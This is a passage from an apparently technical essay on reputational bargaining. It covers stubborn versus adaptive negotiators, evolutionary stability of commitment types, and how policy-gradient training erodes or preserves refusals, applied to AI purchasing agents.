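The range of demands matters more than their number. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2022) gives an example in which stubborn types demand 40, 60 or 80. Adaptive players end up with 40 each, however rare the stubborn types are, because no type demands anything between 40 and 60.

Abreu and Gul regard such cases as exceptional because the loss persists only if the two sides are exactly tied. For two players with one demand each, this requires r_A / (1 − α_A) = r_B / (1 − α_B). If B loses 2.1 percent a day instead of 2 percent, the tie breaks and the loss vanishes as initial reputations approach zero. But it can shrink slowly. When both agents demand 60 and have initial reputations of one in a million, about half of the loss under an exact tie remains. Exact ties may also be more common among AI agents than among people, since two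 firms with similar costs could deploy copies of the same model with the same instructions.

Lost surplus also depends on when players become committed. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model by Shinsuke Kambe in which players can name any demand, and only afterwards might become unable to lower it. If each of two equally patient players has a 0.05 probability of becoming committed, they agree immediately on a 50–50 split. If the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.01, they agree immediately on a split of about 61–39, respectively. No surplus is lost in either case, although the probabilities of commitment are the same as in the worked examples.

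### Stubborn types that choose their demands

Abreu and Gul's stubborn types don't choose their demands. In the latest version of *Optimally Stubborn*, Sanktjohanser (2025) lets a stubborn player choose its opening demand strategically, knowing that it won't be able to concede later. With this small change, the model no longer gives a clear prediction. When stubborn types are rare, equally patient players can end up with any payoff between 0 and 50 each, and the rest of the surplus is lost to delay.

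In one of Sanktjohanser's examples, each player is stubborn with probability 0.1, and both types choose at random between demands of about 33 and 80 out of 100. Adaptive players choose 80 with probability 0.62, and stubborn players with probability 0.77. If the demands differ, the player asking for 80 concedes at once with probability 0.72. If both ask for 80, they fight a war of attrition. An adaptive player expects to get 37 and a stubborn one 36, so about a quarter of the surplus is lost.

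As stubborn types become rarer, each player's payoff in this kind of equilibrium approaches

1/2 − (1/2 − α₁)² / (α₂ − 1/2)

Here α₁ is the lower demand and α₂ the higher one. With demands of 33 and 80, each player gets about 41 in the limit. With demands of 10 and 95, each gets only 14, and more than 70 percent of the surplus is lost, even though almost no one is stubborn.

Players could avoid this by demanding 50, but that is unattractive in equilibrium because opponents assume that anyone who makes an unexpected demand is adaptive, and so refuse to give in. Abreu and Gul's stubborn types make their usual demands whatever others believe about them, so those demands are never unexpected. But Sanktjohanser's stubborn types must also consider how opponents will interpret their demands.

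This belief is the most questionable part of the argument. If opponents gave every unexpected demand some chance of coming from a stubborn player, everyone would ask for half in the only symmetric equilibrium where both types make the same demands. The 2022 version reports that the wide range of payoffs remains possible under D1, a standard test for ruling out unreasonable beliefs. The result is therefore better evidence that the theory's prediction is fragile than that such large losses are likely.

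Sanktjohanser also finds equilibria in which stubborn players demand less than adaptive ones. In one example, half of all players are stubborn and ask for 33, while the adaptive players ask for 80. A high demand is riskier for a stubborn player because it gets nothing if it meets another stubborn player with an incompatible demand, whereas an adaptive player can always back down. Delays in this example occur only between two adaptive players, so a long standoff means that neither player is stubborn.

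The right model depends on how an agent became stubborn. Sanktjohanser suggests that Abreu and Gul's version suits an employee whose manager sets a fixed demand and leaves no room to negotiate, while the newer version suits a political leader who knows that backing down would be ruinous and picks a demand accordingly. An agent with a habit of refusal left over from training resembles the employee. A developer that picks a demand for an agent it can't later change is closer to the leader.

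### Types that look tough and then give in

Another objection concerns players that seem stubborn only for a time. In *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, Abreu and Pearce (2007) extended the theory to players who keep playing a game while they negotiate a binding contract. They allowed commitment types with much more elaborate rules and still found that, as these types became rare, the theory predicted a specific division of the surplus. But they assumed that every commitment type truthfully announces its rule at the start.

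Wolitzky (2011) dropped this assumption in *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts*. In his example, two players negotiate while playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A tough commitment type defects, demands 1 and never accepts less. If this is the only commitment type, adaptive players get 1 each.

There could also be nine soft types for every tough one. Soft types also defect and demand 1, but at random times they accept even an offer of nothing. An opponent can take 1 immediately or hold out for 2, hoping it faces a soft type. With a discount rate of 2 percent a day, the soft types give in just often enough to make holding out worthwhile. The opponent becomes certain that it faces a tough type only after ln(10) / 0.02, or about 115 days. By then, a payoff of 1 is worth only 0.1 after discounting, so an adaptive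 player gains almost nothing by acting tough. Any division of the total of 2 that gives each player more than 0.1 can now be an equilibrium.

More patient bargainers lose just as much surplus, because halving both discount rates doubles the wait. By contrast, in the one-sided reputation bound, other types make no difference to a sufficiently patient player. But Wolitzky notes that his result depends on adding many soft types and doesn't show that a few would upset Abreu and Pearce's prediction.

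Abreu and Gul acknowledge a related weakness in their model. Suppose a stubborn type demands 60 but would accept anything above 48. Its opponent then has a reason to try an offer just above 48 before conceding the full 60, and the order and timing of offers may matter again.

For AI agents, this means the number of truly stubborn ones isn't enough to predict how much a tough reputation is worth. If most agents that open with a firm demand eventually lower it, opponents have good reason to wait, and an adaptive agent may gain very little by copying a stubborn type.

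### Evidence from human bargaining

Some features of real negotiations fit the theory, such as the many deals that close just before a deadline. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) attributes this to adaptive players who copy stubborn demands and risk missing the deadline when they aren't sure exactly when it will arrive.

Studies of labor disputes reviewed in Wolitzky's lecture found that strikes seem to become more common and last longer when uncertainty about the parties' private information is greater, as theories of this kind predict. But the disputes ended in compromise more often than models of attrition predict, and one side rarely conceded completely. More recent studies, including one of price negotiations on eBay, also found many offers to split the difference and more permanent disagreement than the theory implies.

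Sanktjohanser takes the frequent failure of negotiations on eBay as a sign that stubborn bargainers are common there. This inference is uncertain, because a buyer who walks away may value the item at less than the lowest price the seller would accept.

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the payoffs. In the experiments by Embrey and colleagues, some participants copied the computers' fixed demands, as Abreu and Gul's model predicts. Others instead opened with a demand low enough to leave a stubborn opponent the share it demanded.

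However, participants made aggressive demands more often than the model predicts, and their conflicts lasted longer. The equilibrium calculations may therefore understate the surplus lost to delay when real bargainers imitate stubborn types. Embrey and colleagues conclude that the model is most useful when the source of stubborn behavior is well established, as it was in their experiment because they had programmed the stubborn players themselves.

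## When evolution in a population keeps stubborn types

In the twenty-town game, a chain that always fights entrants earns slightly less than an ordinary chain that copies it until the last few towns. If owners imitated whichever kind earned more, the chains that always fight should gradually disappear. Economists have used evolutionary models of bargaining to study whether stubborn types would disappear too, and in several of these models they survive.

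### Copying what works

The standard model of such imitation is replicator dynamics. Agents from a large population meet at random, and each strategy's share of the population, x, changes at the rate

x × (f − f̄)

Here f is the strategy's average payoff and f̄ is the average payoff across the whole population. A strategy that earns more than average spreads, and the larger its advantage, the faster it spreads. Biologists developed the equation first, but economists have since derived it from imitation and from simple reinforcement learning, as Dawid and Dermietzel (2004) note in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*

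Suppose a population plays the Nash demand game over the rebate of 100, with a third of the agents always demanding 40, a third 50 and a third 60. The agents that demand 40 always get it. Those that demand 50 succeed in two meetings out of three and average 33.3, and those that demand 60 succeed in one out of three and average 20. Agents that demand 60 become rarer because they earn less than the population average of 31.1. Once they make up less than a fifth of the population, demanding 50 earns more than demanding 40, and eventually everyone demands 50.

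A population that starts with a different mix of demands can reach a different result. If two-thirds of the agents demand 40 and the rest demand 60, both groups average 40, and a newcomer that demanded 50 would average only 33.3. Greedy stubborn types survive because they meet enough modest agents who give them what they want, although one bargain in nine fails.

### Adaptive agents that recognize stubborn ones

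In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (1997), Ellingsen added adaptive agents to a population of stubborn types. An adaptive agent recognizes a stubborn opponent and takes whatever the opponent's demand leaves, while two adaptive agents split the rebate evenly. Ellingsen assumed that agents can identify each other through truthful communication but, as Dawid and Dermietzel point out, didn't specify how that communication works. The table shows what the agent in each row earns against three kinds of opponent.

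| | Against stubborn 50 | Against stubborn 60 | Against adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stubborn 50** | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| **Stubborn 60** | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| **Adaptive** | 50 | 40 | 50 |

If everyone is adaptive, a newcomer that insists on 60 earns 60 while the others earn 50, so its strategy spreads. Agents that insist on 50 can prevent this, because the newcomer gets nothing from them. If a fraction a of the population is adaptive and the rest insist on 50, the newcomer earns 60 × a, which exceeds 50 only if a is above 5/6. A newcomer that demands the whole rebate earns 100 × a, which exceeds 50 if a is above 1/2. The equal split is therefore safe from every demand only if more than half of the population insists on 50.

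This is Ellingsen's result for a rebate, or "pie", of known size. Such populations, and no others, are neutrally stable, meaning that no rare newcomer can do better than the agents already there. The stubborn types that survive ask for half.

In every column of the table, an adaptive agent earns at least as much as one that insists on 50. In a population of only these two kinds, everyone earns 50, so the stubborn share can drift below half.

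Uncertainty about the size of the pie gives adaptive agents an advantage. Ellingsen found that when the environment is noisy enough, they coexist with greedy stubborn types, and some bargains fail. An earlier version of the paper, Ellingsen (1995), described this as a trade-off between commitment and flexibility, in which flexible agents attract greedy ones.

A small example, which is not Ellingsen's, shows how this can happen. Suppose the rebate is equally likely to be 80 or 120, and only adaptive agents can adjust to its actual size. Two agents that insist on 50 fail to agree whenever the rebate is 80, so they average 25 each. An adaptive agent that meets one of them gets 30 or 70, for an average of 50. Adaptive agents therefore spread, but then an agent that insists on 60 can get 60 from each adaptive agent it meets.

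| | Against stubborn 60 | Against adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| **Stubborn 60** | 30 | 60 |
| **Adaptive** | 40 | 50 |

When each kind makes up half of the population, both earn an average of 45. An agent that insisted on 80 would get 80 from the adaptive half and nothing from the half that insists on 60, an average of 40, and no other fixed demand earns more than 45. One bargain in eight fails, because two agents that each insist on 60 meet a quarter of the time, and in half of those meetings the rebate is only 80, which is too little to meet both demands.

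### Why the equal split breaks down

Dawid and Dermietzel tested the result for a known pie in simulations with 100 agents, which bargained in random pairs for 50,000 periods. Each agent's strategy was either a fixed demand (a multiple of 10 from 0 to 100) or adaptive play. Agents occasionally copied a successful agent's strategy, but with probability 0.01 a copying agent adopted a random strategy instead.

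When only stubborn strategies were available, the population quickly settled on demands of 50 and stayed there. This happened regardless of how often agents updated their strategies or how strongly they favored the most successful ones.

Adding the adaptive strategy made the population less stable. In one typical run, the equal split lasted until roughly period 25,000 and then collapsed for almost 10,000 periods. Before the collapse, the share of adaptive agents had grown, partly by chance and partly because a few agents had briefly insisted on 20, which adaptive agents could exploit. Then a few mutants began demanding the whole rebate. This worked very well against adaptive agents, so the strategy spread until almost no agents were left to accept that demand, and average payoffs fell close to zero.

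Recovery was slow. Pairs of compatible demands such as 70 and 30 emerged, and adaptive agents did well against them. But when adaptive agents returned, demanding everything became profitable again, and the cycle repeated until a population that insisted on 50 happened to form.

The results depend heavily on how agents choose whom to copy. In most of the simulations, an updating agent observed a random group and copied its most successful member. A larger group means stronger selection pressure, and with a group of 100 everyone copies the best agent in the population. The table gives the average distance of demands from 50, in points, over 20 runs of each kind.

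| When agents update | Group of 5 | Group of 30 | Group of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together, every 50 periods | 21.9 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| All together, every 5 periods | 8.9 | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| At random times, every 50 periods on average | 15.6 | 16.9 | 8.3 |
| At random times, every 5 periods on average | 13.1 | 7.3 | 4.1 |

Stronger selection pressure generally kept demands closer to 50. The equal split broke down more often, because a couple of mutations could be enough to convert the whole population, but it also recovered much faster. In the top row, agents earned an average of 29.7 with groups of 5 and 46 with groups of 100. Pairs that agreed always averaged 50 each, so about 40 percent of the surplus was lost with groups of 5 and 8 percent with groups of 100.

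More frequent updating usually helped too, because it let the population escape from a bad state sooner. But when all the agents copied the single best performer at the same moment, updating every 50 periods worked better than updating every 5, which let a few lucky bargains determine everyone's strategy. Whether agents should update together or at random times depended on the other settings.

These results weaken the prediction of an equal split, but they don't contradict Ellingsen's mathematics, which concerns whether small disturbances die out. Dawid and Dermietzel kept introducing mutations, which could add up over 50,000 periods. They also describe a 2002 study by Carpenter with 1,000 agents and no mutations, in which the population usually followed replicator dynamics closely. Even without mutations, the population reached the equal split only if enough agents insisted on 50 at the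 start.

### Stubborn types that no one can recognize

Adaptive agents know whom they are facing in Ellingsen's model, but in a war of attrition they have to learn this from the opponent's refusals. Abreu and Sethi (2003) studied evolution in this setting in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*. They assumed that adaptive play carries a small payoff penalty because it is more sophisticated than following a fixed rule. They proved that, however small this penalty is, a population can be evolutionarily stable only if it contains stubborn types.

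A purely adaptive population is vulnerable to stubborn agents. Equally patient adaptive agents agree on 50–50 at once, so an agent that always insists on 50 gets the same share without the burden of sophistication. This argument only explains stubborn types that ask for half, but greedy ones can also survive, as the symmetric case from the previous section shows. The figures below are an illustration, not Abreu and Sethi's own calculation.

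Suppose both agents demand 60, each day of delay reduces the value of a deal to each of them by 2 percent, and a fraction z of the population is stubborn. An adaptive agent earns 40 on average, before subtracting the cost of sophistication. It is indifferent about when to concede, so we can consider the most patient mimic, which holds out until the last day on which an adaptive opponent might concede and then accepts 40. Until that day, it behaves exactly like a stubborn type.

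The probability that the opponent is still holding out on the last day is z, because only stubborn opponents are left. Delay has by then reduced the value of 40 to 40 × z^0.5, since agents concede at 4 percent a day, twice the rate at which payoffs lose value. The mimic's entire advantage is therefore

z × 40 × z^0.5 = 40 × z^1.5

If adaptive play costs c per bargain, the two kinds earn the same when 40 × z^1.5 = c.

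| Cost of adaptive play, out of 100 | Share of stubborn types | Longest standoff between adaptive agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4% | 138 days |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 100 days |
| 1 | 8.5% | 61 days |
| 5 | 25% | 35 days |

When stubborn types are below this share of the population, they earn more than adaptive agents and spread, but when they are more common, they meet each other too often and decline. Making the payoff penalty for adaptive play ten times smaller reduces the stubborn share by a factor of only 4.6, so even a very small penalty can sustain a noticeable number of stubborn types.

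The same reasoning applies to the real fighters in the twenty-town game. They earn 0.75 less than ordinary chains over the whole game, so they would do better than ordinary chains if working out when to stop fighting reduced an ordinary chain's payoff by more than that.

The illustration allows only one stubborn demand, but others would evolve. An agent that insisted on 40 would do better than the adaptive agents because it would get 40 at once from everyone who demands 60 and would lose no payoff to sophistication. Suppose such agents join the population and get only 40 even when they meet each other. If sophistication reduces an agent's payoff by 1, all three kinds earn 40 when about 5 percent of the population insists on 40 and 8 percent insists on 60. Agents that insist on 50 could then upset this balance.

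Abreu and Sethi find that stability limits which stubborn types can coexist and in what proportions. According to *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022), the result also requires the initial population to include compatible pairs of stubborn types, such as 40 and 60.

The limits still allow a wide range of outcomes. In an earlier version, Abreu and Sethi (2001) reported that stable populations can reach agreement immediately, lose the entire surplus, or do anything in between. Stubborn types are most common when almost none or almost all of the surplus is lost. A population can therefore have many stubborn types and still bargain smoothly if their demands are compatible.

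Outside options can make greedy stubborn types much harder to sustain. Heggedal and colleagues build on a result by Compte and Jehiel that adaptive agents have no reason to mimic a demand if opponents would rather leave than accept it. Suppose either agent can end the bargain, leaving both with 45. A rare agent that insists on 60 gets only 45 because adaptive opponents leave. Adaptive agents get 50 from one another, so the stubborn agent can spread only if adaptive play itself reduces their payoff by more than 5. An agent that insists on 50 is unaffected.

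In an experiment by Heggedal and colleagues, some participants might face a computer that insisted on 70 percent of the total. Participants copied the computer's demand much less when they had an outside option worth a third of the total. But they also took it more often than the theory predicts, apparently because they disliked unequal offers, and overall efficiency did not improve. Aggressive demands remained common in later games, which Heggedal and colleagues take as a sign that some participants were stubborn themselves.

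### How visible an agent has to be

Some research applies evolution to preferences instead of actions. Each agent does whatever best satisfies its preferences, but those preferences spread according to its real payoff, which may differ from what it prefers. A preference that looks like a mistake can survive if it makes opponents give way.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that some such distortion benefits a player in almost every game with smooth payoffs, provided that opponents can see it. One of their examples works like competition between two firms that choose how much to produce. With illustrative numbers, let a firm that produces x while its rival produces y earn

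x × (100 − 0.5y − x)

If both firms judge their returns correctly, each produces 40 and earns 1,600. If one firm is known to overestimate its return on each unit by 5, it produces 42.7 and its rival cuts production to 39.3. The overconfident firm then earns 1,607 and the rival 1,547. Overconfidence would have cost the first firm 7 if the rival had stayed at 40, but the rival's production cut adds about 14 to the first firm's earnings.

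The proof generalizes this comparison. A slight bias barely hurts a player already near its best action, while the opponent's reaction to the bias has a larger effect. Selection therefore doesn't eliminate such biases. In the example, selection leads both firms to overestimate their returns by about 5.3. Each earns 1,551, which is less than if neither were biased.

An overconfident firm isn't a stubborn type, because it still adjusts to what its rival does. The theorem also doesn't cover the Nash demand game, where asking for slightly too much reduces the payoff to zero. But it supports Ellingsen's basic point that a visible commitment can be worth having even when it looks irrational.

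Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, reached a conclusion less favorable to greedy commitments. They allowed players in two-player games to have any preferences, and found that only efficient outcomes can be stable if opponents can observe those preferences. This rules out a population that keeps losing surplus to incompatible demands.

Economists explain this with the secret handshake argument. A newcomer can treat the existing agents exactly as they treat one another, so it does no worse than they do. But when two newcomers recognize each other, they split the surplus without conflict, so newcomers earn more on average and spread.

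Dekel and colleagues found that when preferences are completely hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium. They also found that every strict equilibrium, in which any change of action makes a player worse off, is stable. A hidden commitment to 60 is useless in a single simultaneous bargain because no opponent can respond to it. In Abreu and Sethi's setting, types are also hidden at first, but bargaining takes time and opponents learn something about a player's type from each refusal.

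Between these two cases, how much a signal reveals matters more than how often opponents receive it. Dekel and colleagues found that a signal that fully reveals preferences can make a strict equilibrium unstable even if opponents rarely receive it. Pardo's reply, *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (2017), showed that if the signal is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria are stable no matter how often opponents receive it. By analogy, occasional looks at a purchasing agent's instructions could have more effect on which agents survive than constant vague reports about its style.

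In their review of this literature, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, Alger and Weibull (2018) conclude that evolution favors plain material self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is so large and well mixed that agents with a rare new preference almost never meet each other.

### Populations of AI agents in training

Population training resembles these models because developers copy agents according to their scores. But it often uses few agents, such as the eight in the Pommerman project, so it is closer to Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations than to replicator dynamics, which assumes a population so large that luck averages out. Among eight agents, a few lucky bargains could determine which strategy spreads.

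The choice of score matters even more. The models above all reward an agent for the size of its own share, so a failed bargain lowers its score. Suppose developers instead ranked bargaining agents by how often they got more than their opponent, as they might in a competitive game. An agent that insisted on 60 would beat every adaptive agent and tie at zero with others like itself. It could never lose, so this score would favor greedy stubborn types no matter how many deals they ruined.

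Opponents can recognize a stubborn agent more easily in longer episodes. Agents in training usually see one another's moves but not weights. In a single exchange of demands, an agent cannot tell what type of opponent it faces unless the developers reveal the opponent's identity. Over a long episode it can learn this, as the agents trained by Weis and colleagues did. Long episodes therefore bring training closer to Ellingsen's setting, including the risk that adaptive agents crowd out those that insist on half and leave the population vulnerable to greedy demands.

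The assumption that adaptive play has a cost is the least certain of the three. A neural network of a given size normally performs the same amount of computation per step whether its policy is fixed or adaptive, so the cost in Abreu and Sethi's model may be zero. A language model that writes out its reasoning about an opponent before replying could incur a real cost, but this affects selection only if the developers subtract it from the score. On the scale of the earlier table, an extra dollar of computation would sustain a stubborn share of 0.4 percent in a bargain over $10,000 and 8.5 percent in a bargain over $100.

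Training may also favor simple policies even when it doesn't penalize computation. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton note in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* that developers often penalize complex policies in reinforcement learning, and that neural networks may be biased toward simple functions anyway. In their model, each agent either takes a fixed action or chooses the best response according to its preferences, and opponents can see which it does.

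If there is only one game and responding puts an agent at even a slight disadvantage, the only stable strategy is a fixed action. But that action is the one both players would choose in the game's ordinary equilibrium, so selection produces a commitment type that makes no greedy demand. Complexity also weakens the secret handshake, because an agent needs a more complicated rule to treat newcomers and existing agents differently.

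The result changes when agents play several games and are penalized for each additional fixed action they store. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of 10 agents that played two games. When the storage penalty was high enough, agents that computed their responses usually took over, because one general method replaced two separate rules. Agents with a single fixed action still won when the games were nearly identical or when one of them almost never occurred. At intermediate penalties, the population often kept switching between responsive agents and agents with fixed actions.

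For purchasing agents, this suggests that a fixed demand is most likely to survive if training always uses the same kind of bargain and rebate size. The evidence is limited because DiGiovanni and colleagues didn't study bargaining and, in most of their simulations, set the storage cost just high enough for responsive agents to win. They suggest that the model might help predict how reinforcement-learning agents behave, but they didn't train any.

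## What gradient updates do to demands and refusals

Gradient-based training adjusts a single policy, while the evolutionary models copy whole strategies. An opponent's later concessions count toward a gradient update only if they occur within the same episode, so whether training rewards holding out depends on when and how the opponent changes.

### Three kinds of opponent

Suppose a purchasing agent can demand 60 or accept 40, and its opponent always does the same thing. If the opponent always insists on 60, demanding 60 earns the agent 0 and accepting earns it 40, so it learns to accept. If the opponent always settles for 40, the agent learns to demand 60, although its demand doesn't affect what the opponent does. An agent trained only against opponents that settle for 40 may keep demanding 60 even where that earns nothing, as the fixed-rule claim predicts.

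Now suppose an episode contains ten bargains. The opponent insists on 60 in the first three, but if the agent refuses all three times, the opponent settles for 40 from then on. Accepting 40 every time earns the agent 400. Refusing the first three and then getting 60 in each of the other seven earns 420. Because the refusals and the concessions they produce occur in the same episode, the gradient update can reinforce the refusals.

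Even then, the agent may not learn to hold out, because a gradient compares only neighboring policies. If the agent holds out with probability q in each of the first three bargains and afterwards takes whatever the opponent leaves, its expected total is

400 − 120q + 140q³

The agent's expected payoff falls as q, its probability of holding out, rises to about 53 percent, and increases after that. An agent that begins by holding out 30 percent of the time therefore learns to give in, even though always holding out would earn more. In an episode of 100 bargains, the turning point drops to 14 percent.

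The remaining case is an opponent that changes only when its own training updates it. Each episode is now a single bargain, and the opponent's policy stays the same throughout. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, write the plain update for agent 1 as

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁

Here V₁ is agent 1's expected reward, which depends on both agents' weights, and δ is the step size. The derivative holds the opponent's weights θ₂ fixed. To count agent 1's effect on the opponent's next update, Foerster and colleagues add a term. With one weight per agent, it is

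δ · η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

where η is the opponent's step size. The factor ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much agent 1 gains when the opponent's weight changes. The other derivative measures how much agent 1's weight affects the opponent's update.

The plain gradient omits an agent's effect on its opponent's next update, and that effect can outweigh the one it includes. Take the rebate version of Chicken, where two agents that yield get 50 each, a lone holdout gets 60 and leaves 40, and two holdouts get nothing. Suppose each agent's only weight is its probability of holding out, which starts at 30 percent, and the step size is 0.01. If one agent raises its probability to 31 percent, its expected payoff in the current bargain falls by 0.05. But the opponent's next update then leaves the opponent's probability of holding out half a percentage point lower than it would otherwise be, which is worth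 0.125 to the agent. The agent would gain 0.075 overall by holding out more, but the plain gradient includes only the loss, so following it makes the agent hold out less.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) describes plain learners as treating other agents as a static part of the environment. Its examples include learners that use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits the size of each update.

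Designers can change which effects the gradient includes by lengthening the episode. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), the other agents update at intervals within one long episode. Their learning between bargains is then part of the episode, so an ordinary policy gradient includes the agent's effect on it.

An agent that holds out teaches its opponents to yield and benefits when they do, even if the gradient leaves this effect out. But no update then makes the agent hold out in order to teach them.

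### How slowly a refusal erodes

A policy of refusing low offers can be valuable because it deters them. If the gradient omits that benefit, training only pushes the agent toward accepting, and the result depends on how strong that push is.

Suppose low offers of value l make up a fraction x of all bargains, and the agent refuses them with probability p. A single weight θ controls p through the softmax function, which with two actions is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). Refusing earns nothing, so low offers contribute x · l · (1 − p) to the agent's expected reward. The gradient changes the weight at the rate

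dθ/dt = −x · l · p(1 − p)

with time measured as the number of bargains multiplied by the step size. A change in θ changes p by a further factor of p(1 − p), which gives

dp/dt = −x · l · p²(1 − p)²

Refusals therefore erode in proportion to how often low offers arrive and how much they are worth. They also erode very slowly when p is close to 1. The basic update multiplies the gradient by the reward, and a refusal earns 0, so it changes nothing. All the learning comes from lapses in which the agent accepts. (Many methods first subtract an average reward. Refusals then produce updates too, but the expected change is the same.)

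The table shows how many bargains it takes for the refusal rate for an offer of 40 to fall to 50 percent, under the average dynamics with a step size of 0.001.

| Refusals at the start | Every offer is low | One offer in 10 is low | One offer in 100 is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 330 | 3,300 | 33,000 |
| 99% | 2,700 | 27,000 | 270,000 |
| 99.9% | 25,000 | 250,000 | 2.5 million |

Training barely weakens a threat that opponents rarely test. But the formula is never positive, so this kind of training can preserve a refusal but cannot create one. The refusal has to come from somewhere else, such as an earlier stage of training or longer episodes in which refusing increased the reward.

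Real networks don't have a separate weight for each kind of offer, so training on common offers of 50 may also make an agent more or less likely to refuse rare offers of 40. Some optimizers, such as Adam, rescale each weight's updates by their recent size, which could speed up the erosion if a weight mattered only for rare refusals. The figures therefore mainly illustrate how strongly the erosion depends on p and x.

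### When low offers stop coming

The discussion so far has assumed a constant frequency of low offers, but proposers learn too. If responders refuse often enough, proposers stop making low offers, and the pressure on responders to accept disappears. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) studies whether proposers learn to stop making low offers before responders learn to accept them in the ultimatum game, where a proposer offers a division and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. Standard theory predicts that responders accept any positive amount and that proposers, knowing this, offer almost nothing.

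Gale and colleagues analyzed a small version of the ultimatum game in which a high offer gives each side 2. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts. The proposer does better with a low offer only if responders refuse it less than a third of the time.

Suppose half of the offers are low at first and responders refuse 70 percent of them. Under replicator dynamics, low offers die out, and about half of the responders are still prepared to refuse. If responders begin by refusing only 50 percent, low offers become slightly less common for a while, but the refusal rate then falls below a third and low offers take over.

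Two policy-gradient learners behave somewhat differently because the proposer's learning also slows near 0 and 1. As the proposer makes fewer low offers, it gets fewer chances to learn to avoid them. Low offers therefore never quite disappear, and in this game refusals always erode to a third eventually, after which low offers become more common again. The next table applies the erosion formula to both sides, again starting with half of the offers low.

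| Refusals at the start | Rarest that low offers become before they return |
|---|---|
| 70% | 6 in 100 |
| 80% | 1 in 560 |
| 90% | 1 in 24 million |

In the bottom row, the return would take more than a billion bargains at a step size of 0.01, so the refusal is effectively permanent. A fairly small difference in how the agent started determines whether its refusal lasts this long or is temporary, as in the top row.

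Gale and colleagues added noise to their model to check that refusals don't survive merely because low offers vanish completely. A small fraction of agents misreads the game and learns a strategy suited to a different one. Noise among proposers keeps low offers coming, so responders learn to accept them, while noise among responders keeps bringing refusals back. In the small game, when noise is very low, refusals can survive only if responders are more than 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8, times as noisy as proposers.

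The full game had a total of 40 to divide, and each responder had a minimum acceptable offer. All offers and minimums were equally common at the start. Without noise, proposers ended up offering 9. With noise among proposers, the result depended on the relative noise of the two sides:

| Responders' noise compared with proposers' | Final offer out of 40 |
|---|---|
| At least ten times as high | 9 |
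| Equal | 7 |
| A tenth as high | 2 or 3 |
| A hundredth as high or less | 1 |

Gale and colleagues expected responders to be noisier than proposers, because people make more mistakes when less is at stake, and a responder facing a low offer has little to lose. When they let noise depend on the stakes, responders became roughly two to three and a half times as noisy as proposers, and the final offer was 9 in all 16 versions they ran.

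They warn against attaching much importance to the number 9, which changes with the kind of mistakes agents make and with where responders start. Populations in which every responder at first insisted on 5 generally ended with offers of 5. Some threats also can't survive because they require too many refusals. If an accepted low offer in the small game gave the proposer 5 instead of 3, responders would have to refuse more than 60 percent of low offers to deter them. Noise that pushes responders toward an even mix of accepting and refusing can't sustain that rate.

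Noise in AI training works differently from the noise in Gale and colleagues' model. Developers often give a policy a bonus for some randomness so that it keeps exploring. For a proposer, this bonus sustains low offers, which speeds up the erosion of refusals. For a responder, the usual bonus applies only when a low offer arrives, so it doesn't restore refusals between low offers. A closer parallel to the model's noise is the carryover of habits from one kind of bargain to another when a network learns many kinds at once.

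When training stops also matters. When Gale and colleagues recorded offers at the first sign of stability, every run showed an offer of 7 or 9, including runs in which the offer later fell to 1. A developer who ends training at a similar point could deploy an agent whose refusals were still weakening, and freezing the weights would then preserve those refusals.

Gale and colleagues also point out that refusals are more likely to survive if proposers learn faster than responders, because proposers then abandon low offers before responders stop refusing them. But if responders' noise increases in proportion to their learning speed, faster responders are more likely to keep refusing.

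### Who gives way first

Relative speed matters in Chicken as well, where both agents have the same choices. Take these payoffs, the row agent's first:

| | Swerves | Goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the column agent goes straight with probability y, the row agent earns 4(1 − y) on average by going straight and 3(1 − y) + y by swerving, so going straight earns 1 − 2y more. Each agent should therefore go straight more often if its opponent does so less than half the time, and less often if its opponent does so more than half the time.

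If two agents learn to play Chicken independently by policy gradient, and both start by going straight 60 percent of the time, both learn to swerve more. If one has twice the step size of the other, it gets down to going straight 50 percent of the time when the slower learner is still at 57 percent. From then on, the slower learner does better by going straight, so it learns to do that more often. The faster learner keeps learning to swerve because the slower one never fell below 50 percent. The slower learner ends up going straight and getting a payoff of 4, while the faster one swerves and gets 1.

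If both agents start by going straight 40 percent of the time, both learn to do it more often. The faster learner reaches 50 percent when the slower one is at 43, and then the slower one has to back down. This time the faster learner earns 4. If one agent starts above 50 percent and the other below it, learning speed doesn't matter, and the agent that started higher goes straight.

In each case, training turns one of two identical reward-seekers into an agent that almost always goes straight. The game has only one move, so the agent's policy can't take the opponent's behavior into account. Two such agents from separate training pairs would almost always crash if they met.

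Biologists call the advantage of learning slowly the Red King effect, in contrast to the Red Queen effect, in which species must evolve quickly to keep up with their enemies. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, studied species that benefit from each other but compete over how to divide the benefits. They found that the slower-evolving species is likely to get the larger share, because slow evolution "effectively ties the hands of a species" and lets it commit to threats.

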